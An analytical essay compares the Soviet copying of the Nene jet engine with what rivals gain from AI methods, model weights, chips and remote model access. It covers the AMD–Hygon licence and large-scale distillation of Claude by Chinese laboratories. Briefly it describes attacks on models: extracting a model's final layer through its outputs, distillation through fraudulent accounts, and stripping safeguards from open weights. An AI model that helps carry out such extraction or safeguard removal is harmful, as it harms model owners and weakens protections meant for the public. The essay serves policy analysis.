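Nearly all the production figures are for the RD-500. Building one engine took 20,000 man-hours in 1947, 7,900 by November 1948 and 4,734 by 1 March 1949, close to the target of 4,000. Placha Hetman dates the 7,900 figure to November 1947, but that must be a mistake, because the first engine did not run until the end of December 1947.

The RD-500's quality was poor for some time. Workers had to adjust up to 40% of the early engines individually before delivery. The engine had passed its 100-hour test, but in service it rarely ran that long between overhauls, while the British original ran for 125 hours. Plant 500 in Moscow built 97 RD-500s in 1948 and 462 in 1949, and a plant in Kazan built about 300 more in 1949. Production then stopped in favour of the VK-1.

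There are no comparable figures for labour or rejected blades for the RD-45, the copy of the Nene. Placha Hetman says only that it had the same problems at first. The CIA's informant gives some idea of how much faster workers at Plant 45 had become at making parts for an earlier jet engine. In 1946 a team of two made five hollow sheet-steel vanes a day, and by 1948 its quota was 35 to 40 a shift. These vanes were much simpler than the Nene's turbine blades, but by the time the RD-45 arrived the plant had workers and inspectors who were used to building jet engines.

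Soviet factories later passed this experience on to Poland. In 1955 Moscow sold the Poles a licence for the RD-45F, a version of the Nene copy, although it had paid Britain no royalty for the engine.

### The VK-1

Klimov's bureau had kept its plan for a more powerful engine and revised it using what it had learned from the Nene. Designers proposed increasing the airflow and burning the fuel at a higher temperature. According to Sukhanovsky, Klimov agreed to increase the airflow but strictly forbade raising the temperature. A hotter engine would have put more strain on the blades, the part that Soviet industry found hardest to make.

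The VK-1 had larger combustion chambers and a larger turbine than the Nene. Its airflow was 45 kilograms a second, up from 41, and its thrust was nearly 6,000 pounds, up from about 5,000 (26.5 kilonewtons, up from 22). By Placha Hetman's figures it weighed 20% more than the Nene, so its thrust-to-weight ratio hardly changed. Sukhanovsky says that the VK-1 weighed the same as the RD-45F. If both are right, the RD-45F, a Soviet copy of the Nene, was already about 20% heavier than the original.

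Klimov's ban on higher temperatures probably did not last. Thrust rose by 19% but airflow by only 10%, so the rest of the gain must have come from a faster jet, which requires hotter gas or higher pressure. Stepan Mikoyan says good blade material allowed the designers to raise the gas temperature. If he is right, part of the VK-1's advantage over the Nene came from Soviet progress with the alloy.

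The new engine, the VK-1, passed its state tests early in 1949, and on 14 May the government ordered it into production with a running life of 100 hours. Three days later it told Klimov to raise that to 250 hours within a year. He reached 200 hours in 1950 and 250 in 1952. The VK-1 passed the Derwent V's running time about three years after the copying began, although the two engines differed in size and the British had kept developing theirs.

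Fitting the VK-1 to the MiG-15 was harder. The air force complained of vibration and of a control system that did not work properly above 6,000 metres (about 20,000 feet). The pilot could not move the throttle sharply, as combat required, without risking a shutdown. The aircraft passed on the fourth attempt, and the government approved it in June 1950. These faults came from Soviet changes to the engine, so measuring Nenes would not have prevented them. Soviet pilots in Korea praised the VK-1. One recalled that it could run at full power for almost a whole flight, and that it kept running after bullets or splinters had knocked out eight turbine blades.

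### Whether know-how was the real secret

The Nenes gave Soviet engineers a proven shape and a sample of the metal, but the engineers still had to find the tolerances and develop an alloy, and their factories had to learn to make thousands of good blades. George Wigg, the Labour member who defended the sale in 1953, said that the Soviets could not get the know-how even if they got the engine. He was right that the engine did not contain it, but wrong to think that this would stop them.

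Judged by development time, experience with jet engines was worth more than a finished engine to copy. Rolls-Royce ran the first Nene less than six months after starting its design. Soviet engineers had finished engines to work from, but needed more than ten months from the decision to copy the Derwent V to the first run of the RD-500. Rolls-Royce had built jet engines before and could buy suitable alloys.

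In 1990 the economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the term "absorptive capacity" for a company's ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability depends on what the company already knows, so doing research also helps a company learn from others. Klimov's bureau fits this description, since it had copied a French engine and a German one and ran gas dynamics courses for designers who had trained on piston engines. The Soviet Union also had a materials institute to work on the alloys and a large steelworks, Electrostal, which was often the country's only supplier of special alloys, according to its own history.

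Soviet workers copying the Nene had to learn for themselves much that British workers already knew, because people cannot fully write down the skills they learn by doing. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends so heavily on this tacit knowledge that the ability could be lost if nobody practised it. They pointed out that later bomb programmes took about as long as the first, even when they had help. Soviet physicists had a description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still took four years to test their own.

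In War on the Rocks, Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, quote the former American defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". The history of the RD-500 supports this, but it also shows that Soviet industry could develop the know-how itself instead of stealing it, after a year or two of making bad blades. The copy also didn't have to be as good as the original. It rarely lasted 100 hours, which would have been unacceptable to an airline, but an air force that wanted fighters quickly could replace engines more often.

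Refusing the manufacturing licence was still worthwhile, because with Rolls-Royce's help the Soviet factories would probably have had better blades sooner and fewer engines to adjust by hand. But Britain had already sold them the engines, which saved them the most design work.

### China's jet engines

China has had far more help than the Soviet Union had in 1947, but much less success. According to *Powering Proliferation*, by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues, Rolls-Royce sold China the rights and machinery to make the Spey in 1976 and also provided manufacturing support. The Spey is a turbofan, in which a fan drives some of the air around the hot core instead of through it. The Chinese expected to start production in about ten years, but they did not produce a homegrown version until 2013.

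Chinese agents stole or tried to steal Western data on turbine seals and manufacturing, but Holderness and colleagues found that Chinese industry had not managed to turn it into competitive engines. David Markov, a defence analyst they quote, says many Chinese engineers and managers have not had the apprenticeships and long practice in one specialty that build this kind of skill. Chinese companies also had to import their most complex machine tools. Chinese engines lasted at best a quarter as long as Western ones. In 2022, China's most advanced fighter engine, in development since the late 1990s, had only recently flown on its intended aircraft. The evidence ends that year, so the gap with Western engines may since have narrowed.

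In *Leapfrogs and Shortcuts*, a thesis by an American air force officer, Reynolds (2024) examined three cases in which China illegally acquired American military technology between the 1980s and the early 2010s. She found that theft saved China time and money, but the results never matched the performance of the American originals. The VK-1, by contrast, produced more thrust than the Nene within about two years of the first measurements.

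Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, attribute the difference to the growing complexity of weapons. They contrast Imperial Germany, which soon built a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought, with China, which has struggled to match American fighters. They argue that imitation no longer saves time or money. Modern engines also have to be far more reliable than those the Soviet air force accepted in 1949. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they note that even a 0.1% probability of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter such as the F-35.

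Complexity is probably the larger part of the explanation, because China did build the simpler engine. It put the VK-1 into series production with Soviet help, and also copied the RD-500. The Nene had one compressor wheel and one turbine wheel, and an experienced bureau could draw all of it in two months. But experience mattered too. According to Holderness and colleagues, foreign firms supplied the parts, assembly lines and knowledge for China's early licensed production, and Chinese factories could do the final assembly without developing engineering expertise. Chinese analysts concluded in 2017 that their country had fallen behind because it imitated foreign engines instead of building up its own knowledge step by step. Klimov also imitated, more strictly than most, but he treated each copy as training for the next engine.

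## What a rival would gain from licensed AI methods, model weights and chips

The Soviet Union bought finished Nene engines and had to work out for itself how to make them. An AI company could sell a rival its methods, the weights of a finished model, or the chips that models run on, but none of these sales would be quite like the Nene sale. The table assumes a rival that already has experienced AI engineers, as China does.

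| What the seller hands over | Nearest counterpart in 1946 | What the rival must add | Time until use | Whether the seller can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | The drawings and manufacturing rights that Britain refused | Chips, data and a long training run | Months | No, but it can withhold later methods |
| Weights | An engine that anyone could duplicate without a factory | Computers to run the model | Days | No |
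| Chips | An engine that the buyer cannot copy | Data centres, power, and models to run | Months | No, but it can stop deliveries, and old chips lose value |

### Methods

No laboratory is publicly known to have licensed its frontier training methods to companies in a rival state. Such a licence would resemble the one Britain refused Moscow in July 1946. It would cover what a research paper leaves out, such as the exact settings, the mix of training data, failed experiments, and the engineering that keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks. Chinese laboratories already train large models, so, like Klimov's bureau, they have the expertise to absorb outside technology and could probably use better methods in their next training run.

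A rival can already buy some of what it needs to train AI models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American companies were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. The LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) adds that Chinese laboratories buy training environments, sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring. A laboratory that buys these gets some of the method without a licence from OpenAI or Anthropic.

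### AMD's licence to a Chinese joint venture

The nearest real case is a 2016 deal in which the American chip company AMD agreed to license designs for x86 processors, the type in most personal computers and servers, to a Chinese joint venture called THATIC for $293 million plus royalties. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement* describes the Chinese side as a web of public and private companies, including the state's Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to heise online's *Hygon C86-5G*, AMD licensed complete server processors from the first generation of Zen, then a new design.

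*Chinese Company Building x86 Chips Under Joint Venture With AMD* (Burt, 2018) reported that two years after the deal, Hygon, the venture's chip company, was producing server processors modelled on AMD's. Soviet factories, working without drawings, had the RD-45 in production less than two years after the decision to copy the Nene. But a processor is far more complicated than a Nene, and Hygon could hardly have copied one that quickly by taking it apart.

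AMD shared only one generation of designs with the venture. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, confirmed in early June 2019 that the venture would not get Zen 2 or later designs, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Not Conducting Further Technology Transfers of x86 IP to China JV* (2019). On 24 June, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) named THATIC and two Hygon companies among five Chinese organisations that would need a licence to receive any American item under export control, with a presumption that licences would be refused. The bureau acted because of concerns about Sugon, the supercomputer maker that owned most of THATIC and had publicly acknowledged military customers, and did not object to AMD's designs.

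Three days later the Wall Street Journal reported that AMD had given China the "Keys to the Kingdom". It said Pentagon officials had tried to get AMD to submit the venture to the committee that reviews foreign investment, but AMD had refused, saying the committee had no authority over joint ventures. *AMD Denies Improperly Giving Sensitive Chip Technology to China* (Pressman, 2019) reported AMD's reply that it had briefed the Defense and Commerce departments from 2015, that no agency had objected, and that Commerce had told it the technology was not restricted. AMD also said the processors were slower than others already on the market and that it had put protections in place against reverse engineering. Labour ministers had similarly defended the Nene sale by saying the engine was off the secret list.

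The restrictions came too late to stop the transfer. By the end of March 2019 AMD had received $286 million in licensing revenue from the venture, almost the whole fee. Hygon kept the designs and continued to develop them. Its first three generations of chips had up to 32 cores, and the fourth had 64. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker readies 128-core, 512-thread CPU*, Hygon's roadmap describes the fourth-generation chip as having a "new self-developed microarchitecture" and lists a successor with 128 cores. Hygon's engineers had spent years working on Zen, however, so they probably didn't start from scratch. The article calls it unrealistic to expect Hygon to match AMD or Intel in performance.

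Hygon has grown even though AMD remains well ahead in technology. Its revenue rose 66.5% in the first half of 2026, helped by Chinese demand for domestic AI computing, according to DIGITIMES's *China AI chip demand lifts Hygon revenue 67%, Sugon profit 34%*. Hygon could once sell only a version of AMD's processor, but it now has its own line and a protected home market. AMD has lost any chance of selling more to the venture.

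If a licence for AI methods went like the AMD deal, the licensee would learn to make a product one generation old and would keep improving it after the licensor stopped helping. However, AMD's designs were already in products on sale, while a laboratory's best methods are usually ahead of anything it has released.

### How fast published methods spread

Licences matter less if rivals can learn the methods without them. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining its training methods. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with its weights and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, that described the training.

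DeepSeek began with an ordinary language model and gave it problems in mathematics and programming whose answers a computer could check. Training repeatedly rewarded correct answers in the required format. A version trained only this way improved from about 16% to 71% on a hard mathematics exam for American secondary-school students. DeepSeek then added stages to make the answers readable and widen the range of tasks.

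Within days, Berkeley doctoral student Jiayi Pan and his colleagues reproduced the effect for under $30, using a small model and a number puzzle. That same month Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, started Open-R1, a project to rebuild the training data and code that DeepSeek had not published.

These projects reproduced the idea, some of them very cheaply, but a model that solves number puzzles is a long way from the frontier. Similarly, the Nene's published characteristics had been enough for Klimov's designers to make a first sketch of the VK-1, but not a turbine blade. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, say that nobody used R1 itself for economically valuable work. They think that two Chinese models of 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do much of the coding work that made Anthropic its money. Getting from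 R1 to those models took about eighteen months of further development.

Engineers also take methods with them when they change jobs. tilmanr and Schaeffer count returning engineers and espionage among the American sources of Chinese progress. A method known to hundreds of employees, some of whom will leave, probably won't stay secret for long. A licence would therefore mostly save the rival the wait until a method leaked or somebody else found it, which was about four months for o1. It would be valuable because it would give the rival all the unpublished details at once.

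### Weights

To copy the Nene, Soviet engineers had to dismantle six engines, develop a new alloy and spend a year or two making faulty turbine blades. A buyer can copy a model's weights as quickly as any other large file, and the copy works as well as the original. The buyer still needs computers to run the model but can rent them.

A rival that gets the weights does not get the training data or methods, so it could not train the next model from scratch. But it could train the model further on its own data, remove its safeguards, or use it to help with research. Soviet engineers could learn from the Nene by studying it, but it could not work on the design of the VK-1 as a model might. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by Rhodium Group, a firm that analyses China for business clients, notes that laboratories have for years used AI to write code and make their chips run more efficiently.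 It also says that models able to build their successors without human help may be close.

Chinese researchers have already put published American model weights to military use. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers in China, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army, had built a military intelligence tool on an early version of Meta's Llama model. Meta's terms forbade military use, and the company called this use unauthorised but had no means of stopping it. Whether or not Moscow ever promised to keep the Nenes out of fighters, Meta's written ban did not prevent the military use of Llama.

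Chinese companies now publish the best open weights, and the spread of those weights in America gives some idea of how quickly a rival could adopt American ones. The House committees took evidence from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and found that Chinese models were already widely used across the American economy. The committees compare the problem with equipment from Huawei, the Chinese technology company, for which Congress had to fund a $5 billion removal programme. Models are harder to find than radios on masts, because a user can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

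The committees were arguing for American alternatives to these models, and they wrote their foreword to alarm readers. Still, its account of what happens to published weights is hard to dispute. An export licence for weights would give the seller control only until the buyer copied the file. After that, the seller could only decide whether to sell the next model.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

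How much time a rival would save by getting model weights depends mainly on how far behind it is. If Chinese models are seven months behind and would otherwise stay that far behind, the weights of the best American model would save Chinese developers about seven months, much less than the one to four years that the Nene probably saved the Soviet Union.

Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one index, on which every leading model in that period was American. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July CAISI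 (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Zhipu, had probably been the most capable open-weight model at its release but was behind the American frontier. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so its findings bear on its own department's policy. In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thought the gap might reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

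Other estimates compare models' scores and show a much smaller gap. Stanford University's annual AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3%, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The same month the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, fourth in the world and three points behind the best American model, according to Park (2026) in the South Korean newspaper ETNews.

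A small gap in test scores is consistent with a lag of many months, because scores bunch together when the best models get nearly everything right. Cloutier and colleagues warn that a single set of tests cannot measure models from different years. The lag in months also depends on how it is defined. New models appear at irregular intervals, as the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, so an analyst has to compare a Chinese model with the American model just above it, the one just below it, or, as scaling01 prefers, a smooth curve drawn through them all.

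The gap between American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index has also fluctuated, falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, then growing to 9 by that November, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The paper is from SCSP, a think tank that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position against China. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later scored 163 on the index and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158. In the spring of 2026, Epoch found that an eight-point gap between closed and open-weight models corresponded to about four months, so a five-point gap would be two or three months at that rate.

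Kimi K3 was much further behind the best American models in tests of hacking ability. In July Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI asked it to write attacks on 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average and the best American models to step 28.5. Models five points apart on a general index can therefore be much further apart on the hardest tasks.

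That gap may not have lasted. In September an American laboratory reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which its American developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House committees conclude that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind, though the lag in their own example is five months. It is more worrying that an ability one company had withheld became available within five months to anyone with a suitable computer.

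tilmanr and Schaeffer think that the current gap is the wrong thing to measure. They divide Chinese capability into what China produces from its own chips, talent and data, and what it gets from America through smuggled chips, distillation, purchases, spying and the use of American models. They want to know what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. The same division matters for a licence. If the seven months already include a good deal of unlicensed American help, Chinese laboratories would be further behind without it, and a licence would give them less than it seems to, because they already have some of what it covers. SCSP cautions that benchmark scores cannot separate Chinese engineering from gains through distillation, so nobody can say how large each part is.

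### Computing power as the missing alloy

Soviet engineers had the Nene's shape but lacked the metal it was made from. Chinese laboratories similarly have good engineers, published methods and plenty of electricity, but lack chips. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said so publicly, according to *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), a Hudson Institute fellow's testimony to a Senate committee in June.

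Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, the think tank that also estimated the effect of the January chip rule. The institute expects the United States to produce the equivalent of about 6.89 million of Nvidia's Blackwell B300 chips in 2026, and Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. American output would be 43 to 111 times Huawei's. Feith was asking the Senate to pass a package of export-control bills, and the institute also favours strict controls, so both had reason to prefer a large number. The estimate also leaves out smaller Chinese chipmakers such as Hygon.

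Even so, the figure would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to change the conclusion much. Feith's other figures are consistent with it. He says that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that Huawei's newest chip, released this spring, still does not match Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

Huawei's history suggests that the hard part of AI chips is manufacturing them. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the White House under President Biden, said in an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei designed what was on paper the most powerful AI chip in the world in 2019. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, manufactured it. American rules then cut Huawei off from TSMC. By McGuire's account, Huawei made no AI chips until 2024, and the one it then made in China was substantially worse.

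The best chip factories print circuits with machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the Netherlands, under American pressure, does not let it sell them to China. McGuire calls them the hardest thing in the world for China to reproduce. He was defending a policy he had worked on, but nobody has yet shown him to be wrong. Soviet metallurgists could start by examining a British blade under a microscope, but a Chinese chipmaker would learn little from taking apart an H200 about how to build the machine that printed it.

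Chinese companies use foreign chips as well as those made in China. Feith cites an independent estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle figure, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries. Rhodium Group counts all the computing power Chinese firms can use, at home or abroad, and estimates that America will have roughly six or seven times as much in 2027 if Washington does not tighten enforcement. That is far less than 43 times, partly because Rhodium compares accumulated stocks and partly because it includes the chips that China gets from abroad.

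Rhodium tests two policies. In the first, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent computing power through American cloud providers. The gap then falls from seven times in 2027 to five times or three times by 2030, depending on how fast China's chip production grows. In the second, Washington enforces its rules on smuggling and renting and withdraws the H200 licences. The gap then doubles to twelve times in 2027, and by 2030 it is seventeen times if Chinese production grows slowly and five times if it grows quickly. Rhodium thinks the most likely result is a muddle between the two.

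These scenarios show why chips are the easiest of the three to stop supplying. A buyer keeps the chips it has, but they become less useful each year as models need more computing power and Nvidia releases better chips.

The shortage of chips also limits what a Chinese company could do with American methods. Suppose American laboratories have six times the computing power and their methods get twice as much out of each chip, for an effective advantage of twelve times. Giving away the methods would reduce that advantage to six, while giving away enough chips to equalize the stocks would reduce it to two. The twofold gain from methods is an invented figure, but whatever the numbers, the methods are worth less to a rival than the chips as long as the gap in chips is larger. Methods would become the more valuable gift if China learned to make good chips in quantity.

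### Safety know-how

Some knowledge could benefit the country that gives it away. Americans gain if a Chinese model refuses to help someone break into their banks, whereas Britain gained nothing when Soviet factories made the RD-45 more reliable. In late September and early October 2026, attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attackers used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

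The Comet airliner crashes are an aviation precedent for sharing knowledge with rivals. British investigators traced the crashes to metal fatigue and published their findings, which helped every airliner maker, including the American companies that later beat de Havilland, the Comet's manufacturer. Publishing the findings made passengers safer, and few people have called it a mistake.

AI safety know-how includes testing a model for dangerous abilities, training it to refuse harmful requests, and detecting when it deceives its users or evades their control. Safety know-how overlaps with other AI know-how. Training a model on human feedback began partly as safety research and later helped to make ChatGPT a commercial product. A rival could also use a good test for dangerous hacking ability to measure its own progress towards that ability, and perhaps get hints about how to improve it.

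*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses how far cooperation on different safety topics could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. It rates two areas as least risky. These are research on verification, or ways for each side to check that the other is keeping an agreement (for example, on how much computing power it uses in training), and shared protocols, such as common procedures for handling risks. Many of the paper's contributors work on international AI governance and favour cooperation, but they do not assume that all safety research is harmless to share.

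Verification suits rivals because neither side has to trust the other, and because a method of checking is useful only if both sides understand it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a less promising subject, because better refusals do little good in a model that its users can retrain. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write attacks, so Moonshot could have learned something from American practice. But Moonshot was about to publish the weights, and the House committees say anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's open model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

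The United States and China have begun to discuss AI in general terms. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and the Chinese account said that AI should remain under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

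An incident channel is close to the shared protocols that Bucknall and colleagues recommend, and it gives away very little because each side decides what to report. Washington did not relax its controls to get it. Days before Trump left for Shenzhen, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop Chinese developers renting American computing power in overseas data centres. Rhodium calls the rule the bureau's biggest move on technology controls of Trump's second term.

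## What remote access to a model gives away, and what it does not

A company that rents chips can train its own model on them, but a company with remote access to someone else's model gets only its answers.

### What passes between the customer and the owner

The customer's software sends a request over the internet, usually text and sometimes documents, pictures or code as well. The owner's computers break the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and run them through the model's weights. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and the owner sends the answer back and charges the customer for it. The weights, the training data and the methods stay with the owner.

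The owner also receives the full text of every request and knows which account sent it, when, and who paid. When a customer uses the model as an agent that edits files and runs programs by itself for hours, the customer gets finished work instead of advice, and the owner may receive much of the customer's code.

### What an AI company can do that Rolls-Royce could not

Klimov's engineers used up six Nenes to learn the dimensions and materials of the parts. A remote customer has nothing to take apart, which protects a model well but not completely. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, using only outputs available to ordinary customers. The method did not recover the layers beneath, and OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block it.

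An AI company can also check its logs to see how its models are being used, whereas in 1951 Strauss could not tell the Commons what the Soviet Union was doing with its engines. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting answers from the company's Claude models on a large scale to train their own. Anthropic said it had traced some of the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It caught the third laboratory, MiniMax, while it was still collecting answers and before it had released the model it was training.

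Large campaigns are easier to find in logs than small ones. Anthropic's example of a typical request, which asks the model to act as an expert data analyst, looks like ordinary business. It becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. A project that needed a thousand answers would be much harder to notice.

Britain's ban of March 1948 did not bring back any engines, but an AI company can close an account and end the customer's access to the model at once. The customer keeps the answers it already has, though, and may find another way in. Anthropic says that new accounts replaced the ones it banned. According to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Reuters, Moonshot has begun to distil models from Google and Meta because OpenAI and Anthropic had shut it out. Each company can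 withdraw only its own model, so a ban works well only if the others follow.

An AI company can also give some customers less than others. It can refuse certain kinds of request, cap the number of requests, or reserve its strongest model for itself and a few users it trusts. When OpenAI released o1, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and withheld the full text, citing competitive advantage as one reason in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024). Britain could not have restricted the Nene in any similar way, and even the Comet safeguards controlled only who handled the engine.

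Anthropic says it is working on ways to make its models' answers less useful for training other models without making them worse for legitimate customers. That will be difficult, because an answer that helps a programmer can usually also help train another model.

### How distillation works

Distillation is the main way for a rival to gain from a model's answers alone. The rival picks a skill it wants its own model to have, such as fixing bugs in programs. Its engineers collect or write thousands of questions that call for the skill, send them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and keep the good answers. Software can check many answers in mathematics and programming, and another model can score the rest.

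The engineers then train their own model, the student, to produce the teacher's answers. The student reads the question and the answer up to some point and gives a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token the teacher actually used. For an answer of N tokens, the quantity that training reduces is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ | question, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

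where p is the student's probability for the teacher's i-th token. If the student gave that token a probability of 10%, it adds 2.3 to the sum, and if it gave 90%, only 0.1. Repeated over many answers, this moves the student towards writing what the teacher would have written.

Laboratories routinely make small, cheap versions of their own large models by training a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". They have an advantage over outsiders because they can train the student on all the probabilities the teacher computed. A remote customer normally sees only the tokens the teacher chose, so the customer's student learns less from each one.

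A teacher model can also help without supplying text to copy. It grades the student model's own answers, and training rewards the student for higher grades. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers as well as to supply them. It also says laboratories collect tens of thousands of practice tasks this way, which a student can attempt repeatedly.

### Copying the manner and copying the skill

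Early evidence suggested that distillation gave a rival less than it seemed to. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of imitation data, much of it answers from ChatGPT. Hired raters judged the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but on standard tests the models closed little or none of the gap, except on tasks that their training examples covered well. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, orderly manner without its knowledge, a little like the first RD-500 engines, which had the right shape but poor blades. The researchers concluded that a developer would gain more from a better starting model than from more imitation.

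Two years later another group got much more out of far fewer examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose 1,000 questions from about 59,000 for difficulty and variety, and collected the reasoning and answers that Google's Gemini gave. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on these in 26 minutes, using 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. On the 30-question mathematics exam that DeepSeek also used for R1, the model answered 15 questions correctly, up from 8 before the training. It answered 17 correctly when the researchers made it continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, had scored about 45%, or between 13 and 14 questions.

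With only 30 questions, luck could explain a few of those points, but hardly all of them. The two results are also more consistent than they first seem, because the Qwen model was much stronger to begin with and already knew most of the mathematics it needed. Its examples contained long worked reasoning, whereas the 2023 models had learned mostly from finished answers. A thousand examples could teach it to work longer and check itself, but not a new branch of mathematics. Distillation therefore helps most when a laboratory is already good, much as finished engines helped most when a bureau had copied engines before.

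Chinese researchers have been training models on the output of American ones for some time. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query many times.

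The Shanghai researchers also warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation may stop innovating and come to depend on breakthroughs made elsewhere. A distiller starts each round behind because it has to wait until the teacher is available to customers, then collect answers and train on them. The wait can be short. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. A student can also surpass its teacher. Once it has learned to reason, its developers can train it further on problems whose answers a computer can check, much as Klimov went on from the Nene to develop the VK-1.

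### Sixteen million exchanges

The most detailed figures on what Chinese laboratories have collected come from Anthropic, which in February accused three of them of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer. MiniMax accounted for most of the exchanges. The three laboratories mainly sought Claude's skills at reasoning, programming and using tools.

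These numbers are large, but pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, uses far more text. In pretraining, the model learns language and general knowledge by predicting the next token in a vast collection of documents. DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Anthropic does not say how long the exchanges were, so the table uses an assumed 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, for the text each one brought back.

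| Laboratory | Exchanges, at least | Tokens at 2,000 each | Share of 14.8 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.002% |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 0.05% |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | 0.18% |
| All three | 16.55 million | 33 billion | 0.22% |

The three campaigns together amount to about one token for every 450 used to pretrain V3. Even if the exchanges were five times as long, which is possible for programming work, the share would be only about 1%. Claude's answers therefore cannot have replaced pretraining, and the laboratories still needed their own large collections of text and enough chips to train on them.

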